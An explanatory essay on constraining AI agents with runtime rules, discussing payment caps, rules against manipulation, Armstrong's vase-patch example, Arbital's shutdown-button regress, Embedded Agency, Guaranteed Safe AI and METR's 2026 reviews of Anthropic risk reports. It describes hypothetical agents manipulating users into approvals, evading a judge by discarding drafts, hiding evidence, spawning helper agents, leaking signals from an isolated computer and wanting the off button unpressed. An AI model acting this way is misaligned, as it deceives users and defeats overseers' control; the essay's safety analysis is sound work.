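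In noughts and crosses, the domain is small enough to describe completely. If a programmer forbids the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is the centre under another name. The transfer cap is nearly as exact, because a program can add up any series of payments, and no payment of $501 is so unusual that it counts as $500. If the user also limits all transfers together to $1,000 a day, a very capable assistant might discover a hundred new ways to use the bank tool, but every one of them adds to the same total. (It could still send $1,000 just before midnight and $1,000 just after, which a rolling 24-hour total would prevent.)

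An enforcer cannot check the rule "Do not manipulate the user" by adding up a quantity. No short description covers every form of manipulation, just as no short chemical description covers every poisonous molecule. If the rule forbids false statements, the assistant can still mention a plumber's late fee and leave out that the plumber always waives it. If the rule also forbids misleading omissions, the assistant can wait to ask for approval until eleven at night, when the user approves almost anything.

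A judge could score each message, but the assistant can write and discard drafts before it proposes one. If it can predict which drafts will fool the judge, it gets the advantage of many attempts, as it does when it rewords a blocked email, but without leaving a record of refusals. This advantage comes only from searching through more drafts, since the judge is as accurate as before.

The spending cap and the rule against manipulation also differ on the condition about value. Chess programmers never have to revise their program's definition of winning, because the rules of chess define checkmate exactly. The cap doesn't require the assistant to understand why the user wants a limit, because the enforcer only counts dollars. A rule against manipulation requires someone to distinguish informing from pressuring, and people disagree about how to do that.

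In practice, an exact rule such as a payment cap often depends on a vague one, such as a rule against manipulating the user. When a payment would exceed the cap, the agent asks the user for approval. If the designer has blocked the other ways around the cap, the agent's nearest unblocked strategy is to talk the user into approving the payment. The user could make the cap absolute, but would then have to pay every bill above it by hand.

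### What the replies cost

A designer can list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The designer will still overlook some actions, but the agent will be blocked from taking them, so the oversights will reduce its usefulness rather than its safety. For example, the list might allow only one kind of request to the user, a form with a payee, an amount, a due date and two buttons, which the enforcer delivers at six every evening. The agent then can't flatter the user or choose when to ask, but it also can't explain that the bill is high because the plumber found a second leak.

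A list of permitted actions fails when its entries are broad. "Send an email" covers nearly everything the designer was worried about. Entries that are harmless on their own may also do harm in combination. The list tends to grow, since every legitimate task it blocks is a reason to add another entry.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on safe interruptibility, suggests instead that the agent should learn what its earlier patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. When its owner forbids it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when blue vases are also forbidden, it breaks a red one. The robot should infer that it must not break any vase. Armstrong hopes that, given enough varied patches, an agent might even work out restrictions that nobody had mentioned, such as not imprisoning small children.

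In the assistant example, the patches against the relative's account and the gift card might combine into the rule "do not get more than $500 a day to anyone without asking". This rule would also cover routes the designer never considered, such as paying the plumber's supplier. But the enforcer would need a judge to apply it, so it would sometimes wrongly stop the user from repaying the relative for dinner.

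A more serious difficulty is that the robot could learn different lessons from the same patches. Each time the owner objected, a vase had broken and the owner had noticed, so the robot might learn to hide the pieces. Armstrong himself asks whether an agent can learn the intended lesson without learning to manipulate people. Preferring simple explanations doesn't settle the matter, because if a person gives rewards by pressing a button, "the button causes reward" is simpler than any account of what the person values.

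Today's language models probably understand that using the relative's account defeats the purpose of the cap. This makes the pattern somewhat easier to learn, but a model can understand a rule's purpose and still rank plans by whether the invoice gets paid.

The remaining reply is to keep the domain small enough to describe in full. An assistant that only paid eight regular bills from one account would have few possible actions, and engineers could check them all, as they did for the water tank. But it couldn't do anything else the user wanted from an assistant. The approach also fails if the domain isn't as closed as it looks. For example, if the assistant may also write a sentence to the user, its domain includes the user's reactions.

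### The enforcer is part of the world

All these replies depend on the assumption that the enforcer stays intact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of rational agents, gives a reason to examine that assumption by contrasting two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he can observe only through the screen and affect only through the controller. Nothing he does in the game can alter him. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. The survey calls agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them.

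Proofs about enforcers are about agents like Alexei. In Ray's model, for instance,

executed action = G(history, proposed action)

where G is the gate. The theorem holds for any stream of proposals, including one designed to defeat the gate, but it assumes that proposals are the agent's only way to affect the world and that G always works as specified.

The gate G is a program on a computer in the user's home that keeps the totals in a database and gets the time from a network. The user chose the cap, perhaps after reading the assistant's summary of last month's spending. If that summary makes $500 look impractically low, the user may raise the cap to $5,000. The gate will then enforce the new cap correctly, and no step will have broken a rule about transfers.

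There may also be channels that nobody has listed. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* mentions an AI on an isolated computer that produces mobile-phone signals by timing its use of memory. The entry adds that people have already thought of this example, so the real worry is the methods they haven't thought of.

*Embedded Agency* also warns that an agent with a large goal may create another agent to make money, and that this helper may then pursue money at the expense of the original goal. If the assistant asks a helper program to settle an invoice, the enforcer has to check the helper's payments too, and count them towards the same totals.

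None of this shows that a particular enforcer will fail. The survey is about how agents can reason, contains no experiments, and does not analyse gates like Ray's. It does imply that a proof about a gate covers only the gate's diagram, so engineers have to make the installation match it. They can bring Emmy's situation closer to Alexei's by running the enforcer on a separate machine and keeping credentials away from the agent. Separating the user from the agent is harder, because the assistant's job is to write to the user.

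### An agent that does not need restraining

The non-adversarial principle is a proposed rule that sufficiently advanced AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its human operators. Under this rule, if the AI has an off switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. If the AI is not ready for the internet, they should first try to build one that would not use it even if connected.

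Arbital argues that designers who rely on disconnecting an AI are expecting its search for a way onto the internet to fail. They have to anticipate everything the search might try, and the search may be better at this than they are. Even if they succeed, they have used computing power on a search for ways around their own constraint. The entry compares this to a toaster with one part that heats the bread and a small refrigerator that cools it.

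Designers can direct an AI to compute the right action, limit it so that it does not compute at all in an unsafe domain, or oppose it by preventing its actions from succeeding. Arbital favors directing and limiting over opposing. Runtime constraints include both limiting and opposing. CaMeL limits the planner by keeping the stranger's email from it, so the planner never considers the stranger's request. The bank tool opposes the assistant when it refuses a transfer that the assistant is trying to make. The refusal may stop the payment just as reliably, but it leaves the planner looking for another way to make the payment.

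The principle is much easier to state than to follow. Take the rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. Under the principle, the assistant must want the revocation button to exist, want to stop when the user presses it, and not try to influence whether the user does. Arbital describes what happens when designers add such wishes one at a time:

1. They make the AI want the button to exist. It now wants nobody to press it.
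2. They make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it. It now wants people not to want to.
3. They make it want to shut down after the button is pressed. It now creates another agent to finish the job.

This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but in the agent's goals instead of its actions. An AI that never thought about the button would avoid the sequence, but any good model of its surroundings includes the button. The behaviorist genie has the same problem. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

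The principle therefore doesn't give designers a reason to drop constraints. Arbital itself recommends disconnecting an AI under development as a backup, just as a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, even though its engineers plan for the core not to melt. The practical disagreement is over how much a developer may rely on such constraints.

A simple calculation shows what a second line of defence is worth:

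risk = P(agent attempts harm) × P(constraints fail, given an attempt)

If these probabilities are 1% and 5%, the risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a more capable agent has the same aims but gets past the constraints half the time, the risk rises to one in 200. The constraints then reduce the risk by a factor of two instead of 20, and if the agent could always get past them, the risk would be the full 1%. On these made-up figures the constraints are well worth having, but they become less effective as the agent becomes more capable, so they give developers a limited time to improve its aims.

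Constraints also produce evidence about the agent. According to Arbital, if an AI does try to escape, its designers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions failed. Likewise, if the assistant is blocked from sending lab results to a stranger, its developer should investigate the assistant, because merely counting the block as a success loses that information. Many blocks have more ordinary causes, such as a forged email or a misread invoice, and these are a good reason to keep constraints even on an agent with excellent aims.

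### Guarantees with numbers attached

Some researchers want constraints to be more than a temporary safeguard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes that powerful AI should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's behaviour affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

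The water tank's shield is a small example of the same idea. Its model gives the possible flows, its specification forbids an overflow, and computing the winning region serves as the proof. The programme aims to do this for systems with much broader effects.

Critics object mainly to the world model. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is right, and m the probability that the model omits something that matters. Then

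P(harm) ≤ ε + m

If a proof limits ε to one in a million but there is a 1% chance of a serious omission, the combined limit is just over 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. *Embedded Agency* gives a general reason to expect omissions. Any reasoner inside the world, including engineers and their verifiers, is smaller than the world, so the exact truth is not among the hypotheses it can consider. A number of theoretical guarantees hold only if the exact truth is among those hypotheses.

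Supporters can reply that a model can be crude as long as it is conservative. The tank's model omits the heater, and its guarantee still holds. A monitor can also check whether events stay within the model and hand control to a simple backup if they don't.

This answer is convincing for tanks, and probably for payments, but much less so for an assistant that writes to people. Nobody has a model of how a sentence will affect its reader, and a model cautious enough to cover every case would forbid nearly all sentences. The specification raises the same problem, since someone has to define manipulation mathematically before a verifier can rule it out. The programme therefore looks strongest in the domains where the nearest unblocked strategy was already the smallest threat.

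### Why the risk has been low so far

Developers already surround their models with sandboxes, monitors and classifiers that block actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that these safeguards and other factors kept the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that shows only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so in the worst case, where a model is misaligned throughout and nobody has noticed.

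The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

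The review describes itself as relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

The low estimate of the risk is only weak evidence that the constraints work, because they have not been tested against a more capable model. The finding doesn't show that they would fail against one.

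METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR also accepted that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because METR's own tests and other evidence indicated that the model could not do that work. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how the model was used and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

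By November it had become harder to argue that risk was low because models had limited capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. The argument therefore has to be made again for each model, using measurements that are becoming less reliable.

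Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI would work against the people in charge of it. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even over a period of months, because AI that improves AI could make capabilities jump.

If constraints give developers time to improve safety, much depends on whether developers use it. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after this year's incidents. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the latest version of its scaling policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,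 defends the change as necessary for flexibility.
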